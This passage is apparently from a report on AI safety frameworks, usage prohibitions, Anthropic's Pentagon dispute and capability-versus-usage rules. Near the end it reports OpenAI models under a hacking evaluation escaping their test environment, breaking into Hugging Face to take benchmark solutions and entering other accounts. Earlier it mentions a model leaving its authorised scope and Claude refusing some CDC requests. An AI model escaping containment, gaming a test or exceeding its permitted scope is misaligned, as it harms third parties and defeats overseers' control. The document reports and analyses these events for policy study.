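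Anthropic also gave practical reasons. Its thresholds had turned out to be more ambiguous than it expected, so it could rarely offer other companies or governments clear evidence of danger. Safety had gained little influence on US federal policy, which increasingly favoured competitiveness and growth. A single company might also be unable to meet the highest requirements. RAND had judged its fifth and strictest level of security "currently not possible" and likely to require help from the national security community. Anthropic could have defined its later safeguards to be easy to meet, but thought this would undermine the spirit of the policy.

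Williams and Freund report another reason. Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a high threshold, because doing so could have triggered very expensive safeguards or a pause. Any rule that penalizes honesty has this defect. But the same pressure also had benefits. Anthropic says it developed more accurate filters for dangerous biological and chemical content because it needed them to comply with the old policy.

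In version 3.4, Anthropic also dropped some of the preparations that would have made a pause easier. In version 2.2 it had promised to develop procedures for pausing training, run exercises, and warn people inside the company that pauses might happen. It also dropped its promise to notify the US government if a model needed more than the baseline protections.

### Promises that depend on rivals

In an appendix, Anthropic replaced its general promise with three commitments that depend on what competitors do:

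1. If Anthropic has a highly capable model, or will imminently have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and deployment as needed, until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
2. If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument that the risk is contained, it will match or exceed those competitors' overall protection. It will delay as needed until it can.
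3. If Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, and could adopt an equivalent at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it. It will not necessarily delay.

In these commitments, "highly capable" refers only to a model that crosses the threshold for automated research. A model that could replace a leading weapons specialist would not by itself trigger either promise to delay, however weak its safeguards were.

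Under version 2.2, uncertainty about a model's abilities led to stronger protections, but under the new commitments, uncertainty about competitors leaves Anthropic free to continue. Its duty to delay begins only when it has clear or strong evidence about them. Companies keep their plans secret, and Anthropic expects that it will often lack enough information. As Williams and Freund put it, Anthropic used to start from a high level of safeguards that it could lower if rivals did less. Now it starts from a lower level and will go higher if rivals do, or if it has a clear lead.

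Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), points out that the appendix omits the case he considers most likely, where Anthropic faces a strong competitor with weaker safeguards and has no significant lead. If both companies were a month away from fully automated research, none of the three commitments would require Anthropic to wait. He expects Anthropic would go ahead.

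In April 2026, Anthropic added a clarification that it might also pause in cases the appendix doesn't cover. In version 3.4, the company says it "would strongly consider" pausing to improve the safety of its models, but it could consider a pause, reject it, and still keep its word.

OpenAI handled the same problem differently in version 2 of its Preparedness Framework. It kept its requirements, but if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax the safeguards it requires for that kind of danger. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

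This clause is closer to Anthropic's old footnote than to its new appendix, because OpenAI's full requirements apply until it can show that a rival has released a dangerous system. The clause also guarantees better protection than the rival's, but if the rival had no safeguards, even a poor filter would meet that standard. OpenAI's judgement about overall risk would then be the main constraint, and the risk from a second dangerous model can look small once the first is freely available.

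### The objection that people relied on the promise

Many people who feared catastrophe had accepted Anthropic's work on powerful models because of the promised halt. Mowshowitz argued in an earlier post on 1 April 2026 that Anthropic had broken promises that people had relied on.

Much of his evidence concerns what Anthropic employees had told outsiders. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, had told a critic of the original policy that its conditions for pausing were "very clear", and quoted a passage in which Anthropic committed to pause scaling or delay new models whenever its safety procedures fell behind. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, recalled employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast, a reference to Odysseus, who had his sailors tie him up so that he couldn't act on a temptation he expected to feel. In the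 LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, another commenter wrote that people had made career decisions based on the promise.

Mowshowitz thought it better for Anthropic to openly abandon its promise to pause than to break it quietly later, and he thanked the company for admitting the change in advance. He did not argue that Anthropic should pause merely because it had promised to. But he argued that a company should face consequences for breaking its promises even when it has good reasons, and that Anthropic had made it harder for companies and governments to trust each other and coordinate in the future.

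### Karnofsky's defence

Holden Karnofsky led the development of version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy but was not at the company when it made the original commitments. In his post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), which gives his own views, he argued that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy. It had also warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adhere to similar ones. He accepted that readers could easily have thought the company was giving up its freedom to change course, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

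In the LessWrong discussion, he also said that he had hoped conditional promises would create broad agreement and lead to regulation, and that his earlier writing had discussed escape clauses in case irresponsible developers rushed ahead. He thought people should expect a completely new kind of risk management to change dramatically. He suspected that claims that people had relied on the promise were partly true, but was surprised by how few specifics he had seen about who had promised what and who had acted on it.

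Karnofsky's account of his own position is credible, since Habryka agreed that Karnofsky had described the policy to him as a weaker kind of commitment. That is less of a defense for the company, because outsiders had also heard other employees describe the commitment as stronger.

The old footnote is also only a partial defence. It covered a situation in which a rival was passing a threshold without safeguards and Anthropic's models would add little to the danger. Under the new policy, Anthropic can reach a threshold first and continue without the safeguards it recommends if it has neither clear evidence of a lead nor strong evidence that its competitors are well protected.

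One commenter argued that a company has not committed to pausing if it can change the commitment at any time. By that standard, no voluntary policy could contain a commitment. But a public promise can deter a company from an action without making it impossible. The criticism of Anthropic in 2026 was part of that deterrent, though it was not enough to prevent the change.

### The assessment by Williams and Freund

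Williams and Freund reacted rather negatively at first, mainly because they thought dropping the promise made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. A pause would also have been a credible warning to the world, but a Risk Report in which Anthropic admitted to an unacceptable risk and explained why it was releasing the model anyway would attract less attention.

They became more positive after comparing Anthropic's three options. Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused when necessary, but it believed this would leave it unable to do safety research. It could have kept the promise and used the exit in the footnote, but this would have given it an incentive to argue that its own contribution to the risk was small, even when it wasn't. Or it could drop the promise openly and publish more about its risks. They preferred the last option, partly because they had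 already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. They also noted that Anthropic had not lowered any of its existing safeguards.

Their approval depends on what happens next. They worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises without publishing anything more in return. They also thought that Anthropic could have made more firm commitments with little sacrifice, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before it released models above a certain level of ability. This is a strong criticism because neither commitment would have required Anthropic to stop while its rivals continued, so the collective action problem that explains why a company might not promise to pause doesn't explain why it would leave these out.

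### Nine versions in three years

The changelog in version 3.4 shows how often Anthropic has revised its policy:

| Version | Date | Selected changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | First policy |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Requires a positive case that models are far enough below thresholds; extends one testing interval from three months to six |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | Adds thresholds; drops a commitment to define tests for the next safety level in advance |
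| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Excludes more insiders from the threats that ASL-3 security must cover |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Drops the promise not to train or deploy without adequate safeguards; adds Risk Reports and the roadmap |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Clarifies the research threshold; adds that Anthropic may pause in other cases |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust request external reviews and approve the reviewers |
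| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Revises the threshold for novel weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Revises the research threshold; guarantees fully unredacted reports to at least 200 employees instead of all regular-clearance staff |

The first four versions span about twenty months, and the last five span less than five months. Some changes made the policy stricter, such as one in version 3.2 that gave the trust a power executives can't simply ignore. Others removed promises that supporters had cited. Hubinger had defended the original policy by pointing to a commitment that, by the time Anthropic reached ASL-3, it would set conditions for halting at the next safety level. Anthropic abandoned a closely related commitment in version 2.1, explaining that dangerous abilities don't naturally come in discrete levels.

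Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy narrowed the ASL-3 security standard eight days before the company released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections. The standard had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The new version also excluded "sophisticated" insiders, so it did not cover the employees best placed to steal the weights. Anthropic defined these insiders as people with ongoing access to the systems that process the weights, or the ability to request temporary access.

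Anthropic argued that its weapons threshold concerned many people gaining access to an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft, and that few employees could steal the weights. This may be right, but when a company relaxes a standard a week before having to meet it, outsiders can reasonably ask whether the company could have met the original.

Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic promised in version 2.2 to publish changes before they took effect, but in version 3.4 it promises only to publish them by the day they take effect, so outsiders may have no time to object first.

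### Compliance and outside grades

A company can also fail to follow the policy it has. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that it had sometimes fallen short of the letter of the first version of its policy. It had completed one set of evaluations three days late and had been unclear about how to record changes to its placeholder tests. These lapses were in addition to the weak elicitation in some of its evaluations. Anthropic concluded that they had posed minimal risk. They do look minor, and Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing them, but readers can't tell from self-reported lapses how many others there were.

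Outside evaluators mostly grade what companies have written. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks in 2025 on 65 criteria based on risk management in safety-critical industries, and the scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best existing practices from all twelve would have scored only 52%. The Future of Life Institute's 2026 complaint about "weak teeth" is consistent with these results. However, a low score does not mean that a company breaks its promises, since a company that promised very little could keep its word and still score low.

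### Restraint in autumn 2026

Companies sometimes withhold a model even when their thresholds don't require it. OpenAI had planned a public release of GPT-6.1 Astra for October 2026 but shelved it. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported in September that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. For instance, an agent with this fault might be permitted to repair one program but also alter another.

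OpenAI's framework has no threshold for this behaviour. A Critical level of hacking ability would not have ruled out a release either, since OpenAI had already released GPT-6 Astra at that level. The framework may still have contributed to the delay. If GPT-6.1 Astra had its predecessor's abilities, OpenAI needed to show that its safeguards would stop the model from using them without permission, and the test results would have made that harder. OpenAI therefore waited because of how the model behaved, rather than because it had discovered a new dangerous ability.

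In November 2026, Anthropic determined that it had met its threshold for automated research. That month it also delayed a training run and introduced a 14-day waiting period, but meeting the threshold did not by itself require either measure. Version 3.4 contains no waiting period, and Anthropic's plan for that threshold doesn't include a pause. Meeting the threshold can make a delay compulsory only through the commitments about competitors, which also require clear evidence of a lead or strong evidence that they have the risk contained.

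Mowshowitz had written in April that he placed more hope in a company taking a stand at the time than in its promises to take one later. He also promised to admit he had been wrong about Anthropic if it ever paused for an extended period at significant cost. A 14-day wait is too short to meet that test, but the delayed training run could, depending on how long the delay lasted and what it cost.

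## Binding usage prohibitions: statutes, terms of service and negotiated contracts

When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026, nobody outside the company could stop it. A binding usage prohibition is harder to escape because someone other than the person it restrains can enforce it. Such a rule has four parts: a forbidden act, a person who must not commit it, an authority or contract partner who can enforce it, and a sanction for breaking it. An office notice that asks staff not to answer complaints with a chatbot has only the first two. It becomes binding once the employer can discipline staff who ignore it.

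Usage prohibitions for AI come from statutes, from the standard terms that customers accept, and from contracts that a customer negotiates individually:

| Source of the rule | Example of a forbidden act | Who must obey | Who can enforce it | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Inferring employees' emotions from their voices | Companies that supply or use the system | Public authorities | Fine |
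| General criminal law | Breaking into a computer network | Everyone | Police and prosecutors | Prison or a fine |
| Terms of service | Using Claude to write ransomware | The customer | Anthropic | Warning, restriction or loss of access |
| Negotiated contract | Using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans | The US military and its contractors | Anthropic | Whatever the contract allows, such as ending the agreement |

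### Article 5 of the EU AI Act

Article 5 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, lists the Act's outright prohibitions. The German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, says on its page *Prohibited practices* that they have applied since 2 February 2025 and that each case needs its own assessment. These prohibitions are separate from the Act's duties on providers of general-purpose models.

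Most of the prohibitions cover placing an AI system on the EU market, putting it into service, and using it. The first two mainly concern the provider, the company that develops a system and supplies it under its own name. The third concerns the deployer, which is anyone who uses the system professionally rather than for private purposes.

One prohibition deals with manipulation. Going by the legal text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices*, a regulator would have to establish four things:

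1. The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
2. The aim or the effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. Someone therefore takes a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
4. The decision causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

Suppose a shop's chatbot falsely tells a customer that an offer ends in five minutes, and she buys a €20 kettle she didn't want. The shop has deceived her and changed her decision, but €20 is probably not significant harm. If a chatbot poses as an independent adviser and persuades a pensioner to put his savings in a worthless fund, all four elements are probably present. Because an effect is enough for the second element, the fund's promoter couldn't avoid the prohibition by showing that it didn't intend to impair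 his judgement.

The Act also prohibits systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. A call centre would break this rule by using software to judge from employees' voices whether they are bored or angry, and the regulator wouldn't have to show that anyone was harmed. Wanting to improve sales wouldn't qualify for the exception. The prohibition probably wouldn't cover software that analysed callers' voices instead, since the callers are not at work.

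The company that sold the call centre its software for this purpose breaks the same rule, so an authority can act against the seller, the buyer or both. But the prohibition on live facial recognition by police in public places, which has several exceptions, covers only use, so it binds the police force but not its supplier.

*Chapter II*, a guide on an independent website about the Act, stresses that no assessment, paperwork or consent can make a practice prohibited by Article 5 lawful. That is correct, but a company can still use safeguards to keep its system outside the definition of a prohibited practice. For example, a sales chatbot that reliably avoids deceiving or manipulating people doesn't need an exemption from the ban on manipulation. The European Commission's non-binding *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) are meant to help companies interpret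 such definitions.

The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover. For large companies the higher figure applies, which is the percentage once turnover exceeds €500 million. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €700 million. For small and medium-sized companies the lower figure applies, so a start-up with a turnover of €2 million could be fined at most €140,000.

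The Act originally had eight prohibitions. A 2026 amendment, known as the Omnibus, added two that apply from 2 December 2026. They cover AI-generated intimate images of people who haven't consented, and child sexual abuse material. Anthropic and OpenAI already forbid their customers from making either. Under the Act, a public authority can also impose fines, and the prohibitions can apply to a supplier that would never enforce such a rule against its own customers.

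### Criminal law

Many of the worst uses of AI were crimes long before language models existed. Under US federal law, knowingly developing a biological agent for use as a weapon carries a sentence of up to life in prison. The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes unauthorised access to a computer an offence. Neither offence depends on the tool used, so breaking into a computer with Claude's help is the same crime as doing it without help.

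These laws bind people who never accepted a company's terms, including anyone who steals a model's weights or downloads a published model. They also carry the heaviest sanctions. But prosecutors mostly act after a crime, and a prison sentence can't undo the harm from a released pathogen. Laws against attempts and conspiracies let the police step in earlier if they know about the plan.

Criminal law also applies mainly to the attacker. If a general-purpose model gave an attacker some help, its developer would not normally share the guilt unless the developer knew what the attacker intended. Criminal law therefore leaves a developer free to release a dangerous model that nobody has misused yet, the situation that frameworks address.

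### Usage policies as contracts

A company that sells access to a model can forbid much more than the law does. Anthropic tells users in its *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) that the terms are a contract, that they include its usage policy, and that anyone who uses the service agrees to them. OpenAI's *Business Terms* likewise incorporate its usage policies into business customers' contracts, so customers of either company can be bound by rules they have never read.

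The latest revision of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* took effect on 12 November 2026, according to the policy tracker ConductAtlas. The rules that apply to everyone ban designing weapons, breaking into computer systems without the owner's permission, and tracking people without their consent. They also ban some things that have no connection with catastrophe, such as fake reviews, erotic chats, and sustained, needless cruelty towards Anthropic's models. Some of the banned acts are legal in many countries.

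Anthropic allows other uses with conditions. A landlord who uses Claude to rank applicants for a flat must have a qualified person review the ranking, with authority to change it, before acting on it. The landlord must also tell the applicants that AI was involved. An insurer that uses Claude to decide claims needs the same kind of review, but not before paying a claim in full, because that decision only benefits the customer.

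OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) took effect on 20 November. They ban developing, procuring or using weapons, including conventional ones, and doing national security, intelligence or law enforcement work without OpenAI's approval. They also ban political campaigning and using OpenAI's models to train substitutes for them.

Several of OpenAI's rules closely resemble Article 5. OpenAI forbids customers from inferring emotions in workplaces and schools except for medical or safety reasons, scoring people on their social behaviour, and predicting crimes solely from a person's traits or profile. These rules apply by contract, so they also bind customers whom European regulators can't reach. For example, a Texan employer who inferred the emotions of Texan staff without a medical or safety reason would break no EU law but could lose access to OpenAI's services.

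### Detection, suspension and exceptions

Anthropic's Safeguards Team monitors use of the company's products. It can warn a customer, slow or limit their access, or suspend or end it if it merely suspects a violation. OpenAI similarly reserves the right to withhold access where it reasonably believes this is necessary to protect its service, its users or anyone else, and it lets customers appeal. Both companies can therefore act much faster than a regulator that has to establish a breach of Article 5, but an innocent customer may lose access before they can contest the decision.

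Safeguards sometimes block customers who have broken no rule, and Anthropic says that a blocked answer does not by itself indicate a violation. A filter reacts to the content of a conversation, while many of the prohibitions depend on facts outside it. For example, a security consultant is allowed to ask Claude to look for flaws in a company's network if the company has given permission, but a criminal is not. If both type the same words, the filter cannot block the criminal without also blocking the consultant.

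Anthropic addresses part of this problem through verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences, which give approved applicants access with adjusted safeguards. OpenAI can grant particular partners exceptions to its rules after considering who they are, what they plan to do, which safeguards apply and how they will comply. Each exception covers only the approved partner, use and conditions.

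The usual sanction for breaking Anthropic's terms is losing access to the service. This matters to a software company that has built its product on Claude, but less to a fraudster who can open another account. Anthropic forbids banned users from opening new accounts, but it can enforce this only if it recognises them. It also reports any child sexual abuse material it finds to the authorities, who can impose much heavier penalties.

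### Who can change the terms

A usage policy binds the customer much more tightly than it binds the company. OpenAI lists 14 updates to its policy since February 2021. In the early years it reviewed applications before launch, and it still required developers to register them until November 2022, when it switched to monitoring for violations. Its latest revision, announced on 21 October 2026 with 30 days' notice, set out approval requirements for national security and law enforcement work, and for services that resell direct access to its models. Ordinary customers could not negotiate the new terms, though they could stop using the service if they disliked them.

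Anthropic can also relax a rule for one customer or decline to punish a breach. Someone harmed by a forbidden use, such as a person tracked by a customer using Claude, usually has no contract with Anthropic, so they can't make it enforce the ban and would have to rely on the law.

### The Pentagon contract

Large customers can negotiate usage terms. Anthropic says in its usage policy that it may tailor its restrictions for certain government customers if it judges the tailored terms and safeguards adequate. In 2026 this practice led to a dispute with the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War.

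Contracts matter more for military AI because statutes often exempt it. The EU AI Act, for instance, does not apply to systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

The most detailed public account is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which Judge Rita Lin issued on 27 August. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the department awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. By January 2026, Anthropic's usage policy for military work was looser than its commercial one and allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. However, the military policy had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

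In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on a new military platform, GenAI.mil. The department asked Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and let the military and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare.

The department's later public statements made the disagreement sound broader. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, complaining on CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. Anthropic's general policy does forbid both, but the court record describes a separate policy for military work and an offer to remove most of its remaining restrictions. Michael may have had other terms in mind, but the general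 policy is poor evidence of what Anthropic refused in these negotiations.

### What each side argued

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the possible consequences of a mistake. He also argued that AI made possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

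Anthropic also objected on principle, because it thought giving up these limits would contradict its founding purpose. It accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and it offered to help the department move to another supplier.

The department held that the law should be the only limit. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had instructed officials on 9 January to add a clause to all the department's AI contracts allowing "any lawful use". At a meeting with Anthropic on 24 February, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department.

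This argument is strongest in emergencies. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders suggested in December 2025 that the department could call them in real time to request an exception to one of the two restrictions. An officer might then need a company's permission in the middle of an operation, with lives at stake. Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in military decisions beyond the usage restrictions. But even if an exception helped the department, Anthropic would still have decided when to grant it.

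The argument is a better reason to choose another supplier than to punish this one. A department that dislikes a vendor's terms can decline to buy, as Anthropic had already offered to let it do. It is also unclear how much the restrictions would have protected anyone, because they covered only Claude, and the department had also awarded contracts of up to $200 million each to Google, OpenAI and xAI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*. Some lawmakers want Congress to set rules for the military's use of AI or autonomous weapons, and a statute could bind the department whichever model it used.

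OpenAI's published rules now address the same two subjects. They require national security customers to preserve human judgement over high-stakes decisions, including the use of force, and prohibit the use of OpenAI's tools for mass domestic surveillance. These are general conditions, and a negotiated agreement could define the terms differently.

### The designation

Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, excluding it from defence work, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. These threats were hard to reconcile, because the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it.

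Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Department of War. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic, even work unrelated to defence. The department formally notified the company on 4 March.

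In an ordinary contract dispute, Anthropic could have penalized a customer that broke its terms by stopping supply. Here the customer was a government, and it used public powers against the company that had set the restriction. A private customer could have cancelled its own contract but couldn't have ordered thousands of other businesses to do the same.

### Two courts, two results

The government had relied on two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge the designations in different courts. It filed both cases on 9 March.

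The District Court in California considered Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk, which the relevant law defines as the risk that an adversary may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech, denied it a fair process before penalising it, exceeded the statute and acted arbitrarily. She also wrote that the department was free to choose its AI vendor, so her ruling doesn't oblige the military to accept Anthropic's terms.

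Her reasoning relied partly on how the restrictions worked. For military users they were "a purely contractual limit", because Anthropic couldn't see what the department asked Claude or enforce the rules by technical means. It also couldn't alter or shut down a model once the department had installed it. The government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque. The government had also kept negotiating, and on 4 March, a day after the formal determination, Michael emailed Amodei that "we are very close here".

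The other case concerned the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act and went directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the court refused in April to suspend this designation while the case continued. The court weighed a relatively contained financial risk to one company against judicial interference in how the military obtains AI during an active conflict.

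On 25 September the court upheld the designation by 2–1. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote for the majority that the department had reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered authorised and necessary. The majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's noble intentions but held that the definition depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". It did not dispute the California court's conclusions, because it was applying a different law that didn't require a bad motive.

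The two courts also emphasised different ways of restricting a model. A contractual ban relies on the customer to comply, because the model can still do the forbidden task, whereas a trained refusal can stop the customer even if the developer has no access to the model after delivery. The majority's concern is technically plausible, since something like this happened in 2025, when the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem.

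But the department and its cloud providers test each new version of Claude before approving it for operations. Testing can miss a hidden restriction in any vendor's model, so the concern is a good reason to test carefully but a weaker reason to single out Anthropic. The department's best answer is that Anthropic had openly disagreed with it about which tasks Claude should perform, while other vendors had not.

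Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, apparently a repost of an ABC News report. On her reading, a supplier that openly states what it won't allow differs from one that secretly undermines its product. That distinction gives suppliers a reason to be candid, and the majority's approach weakens that reason.

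### Where the case stands

The September ruling lets the Pentagon continue to remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in their work for the department. It does not exclude Anthropic from the rest of the federal government. The California judgment is still in effect, so Anthropic has defeated one designation but remains subject to the other.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. A week later, 17 former senior national security officials supported Anthropic. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports their argument that the department had announced its conclusion before completing the required review. They also warned that AI developers would hesitate to set safeguards if any that the department disliked could lead to a designation. That warning could matter well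 beyond this contract, but it is a prediction, and OpenAI has since published limits on military use without being designated.

The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are limited evidence for this prediction. The case was still pending in late November.

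### A dispute about uses

The court's account of the negotiations, which concerned contract language and two uses of a Claude model that the department already had, doesn't mention Anthropic's framework. The department wanted different terms for that model, with no change to its abilities. Version 3.0 of the framework took effect on 24 February, the day of the meeting with Hegseth, which made Anthropic appear to be loosening its safety rules just as the government was demanding that it do so.

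Anthropic objected to the use of Claude in autonomous weapons partly because the model was not yet capable enough, so a more reliable model would have weakened the objection. A capability threshold works the opposite way, calling for more protection as abilities grow. Anthropic's concern about surveillance does grow with a model's abilities, but the company had prohibited mass surveillance of Americans from the start, without tying the ban to any level of ability.

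Changing one document would not have resolved a problem with the other. Restoring the old promise to pause would not have given the Pentagon the uses it wanted, and accepting all lawful uses would have left the framework's thresholds unchanged.

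## Capability rule or usage rule: the difference tested on cases

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was about what a customer could do with Claude. OpenAI restricted Astra because of what Astra itself could do. The rules behind these two decisions differ in several respects:

| | Capability rule in a framework | Usage prohibition |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of the judgement | What a model can do and how well the developer has protected it | What someone does with an AI system, or supplies it for |
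| Person bound | The developer | The customer, under a contract; users, suppliers or everyone, under a statute |
| Trigger | A finding that a model has reached a threshold, or may have | A forbidden act or purpose |
| Timing | From development onwards, before any misuse | When someone supplies the system, uses it or tries to |
| Proof needed | Evidence about the model's abilities and safeguards | Evidence of the act, and often of intent or harm |
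| Power to change the rule | The developer | The legislature for a statute, the company for its standard terms, both parties for a negotiated contract |
| Consequence of a breach | Mostly criticism, unless a law adds a penalty | Loss of access, a fine or prison |

### A capable model that nobody has misused

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra. The model had no customers at that point and nobody had committed a crime with it, but the finding was enough for OpenAI to pause some of its own work.

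A usage prohibition did not apply. A law against breaking into computers, for example, covers people who break in or try to, and there was no suspect. A legislature could forbid companies to release a model with Astra's abilities without certain safeguards, but that law would be a capability rule with a penalty attached.

Article 5 of the EU AI Act comes closest, because it forbids companies to sell certain systems even before anyone uses them. But the ban depends on the system's purpose, so a company that sells software for inferring employees' emotions breaks it even if the software guesses no better than chance. Astra's danger, by contrast, came from how good it was at a general skill that defenders need as much as attackers do.

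The disadvantage of acting this early is that it restricts honest users to prevent harm that may never happen. Security teams that had done nothing wrong had to wait for Astra's full abilities, whereas a ban on hacking restricts them very little.

### A crime committed with a weak model

Suppose a fraudster uses a small, free model on his laptop to write a million messages from an imaginary bank. If one recipient in 10,000 loses $1,000, he takes $100,000 from 100 people. The law against fraud applies to him just as it would if he had written the messages himself.

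No framework requires anything of the model's developer, because the model has no ability near a threshold. The fraud is also too small to meet OpenAI's definition of severe economic harm, which begins at roughly $200 billion. Losses of $1,000 each would reach that level only with 200 million victims. If the fraudster had used Claude, Anthropic could have closed his account under its usage policy. But he ran a model on his own laptop, so he has no account to close, and the victims depend on the police.

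The result is less clear for models that are capable but not the most advanced. Frameworks cover frontier models, and developers decide which of their models count as frontier. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reports that OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a safety report because, it said, the model was not a frontier model. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Goldman and Kahn that companies had used technical definitions of "frontier" as an excuse not to publish safety evaluations of recent, powerful models. A prosecutor in a fraud case doesn't need to settle whether a model is frontier, since the quality of the model makes no difference to the offence.

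### A stolen model

Suppose that criminals steal the weights of a model that could help them make a biological weapon. They haven't accepted any terms of service, and they don't need an account to use the model. Criminal law forbids both the theft and the weapon, but the police have to find the thieves, who may be in a country that won't extradite them.

A framework can help before the theft. For the threshold on non-novel weapons, Anthropic recommends that a developer's argument for safety cover stolen weights as well as ordinary use of its products. Among other precautions, it suggests central control over the outside applications and software updates that staff install. For novel weapons, the argument should also cover modified weights, because a thief can retrain a stolen model until it no longer refuses harmful requests.

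After the theft, the framework is of little further use, since the thieves can run their copy without the developer's filters. But the government can still use the earlier finding about the model's abilities to estimate what the thieves can now do.

The theft wouldn't show that the developer had broken its framework, either. Anthropic promises to maintain its protections against this kind of misuse, but says it can't guarantee they will stop attackers who keep adapting. Outsiders would have to show that the protections had been weaker than Anthropic claimed, and the company would hold most of the evidence.

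### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, although nobody had told them to attack the company. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July and attributed it to an autonomous agent. Weil notes in *Who should be responsible for OpenAI’s hack of Hugging Face?* that the company reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events but could not identify the model behind them.

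Five days later, OpenAI (2026) said that the attackers were its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that it never intended to release. OpenAI had been testing how well they could hack, using a benchmark called ExploitGym. To measure their full ability, it had reduced their tendency to refuse and left off the filters it uses for customers.

The test environment gave the models no direct access to the internet, but they found a way to reach it. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold solutions to the test, broke in, and took the solutions from a live database. OpenAI described them as "hyperfocused" on solving ExploitGym. They also got into four accounts on other online services.

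Nothing suggests that the agent acted with malice. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously. This made little practical difference to Hugging Face, which still had an intruder in its production systems.

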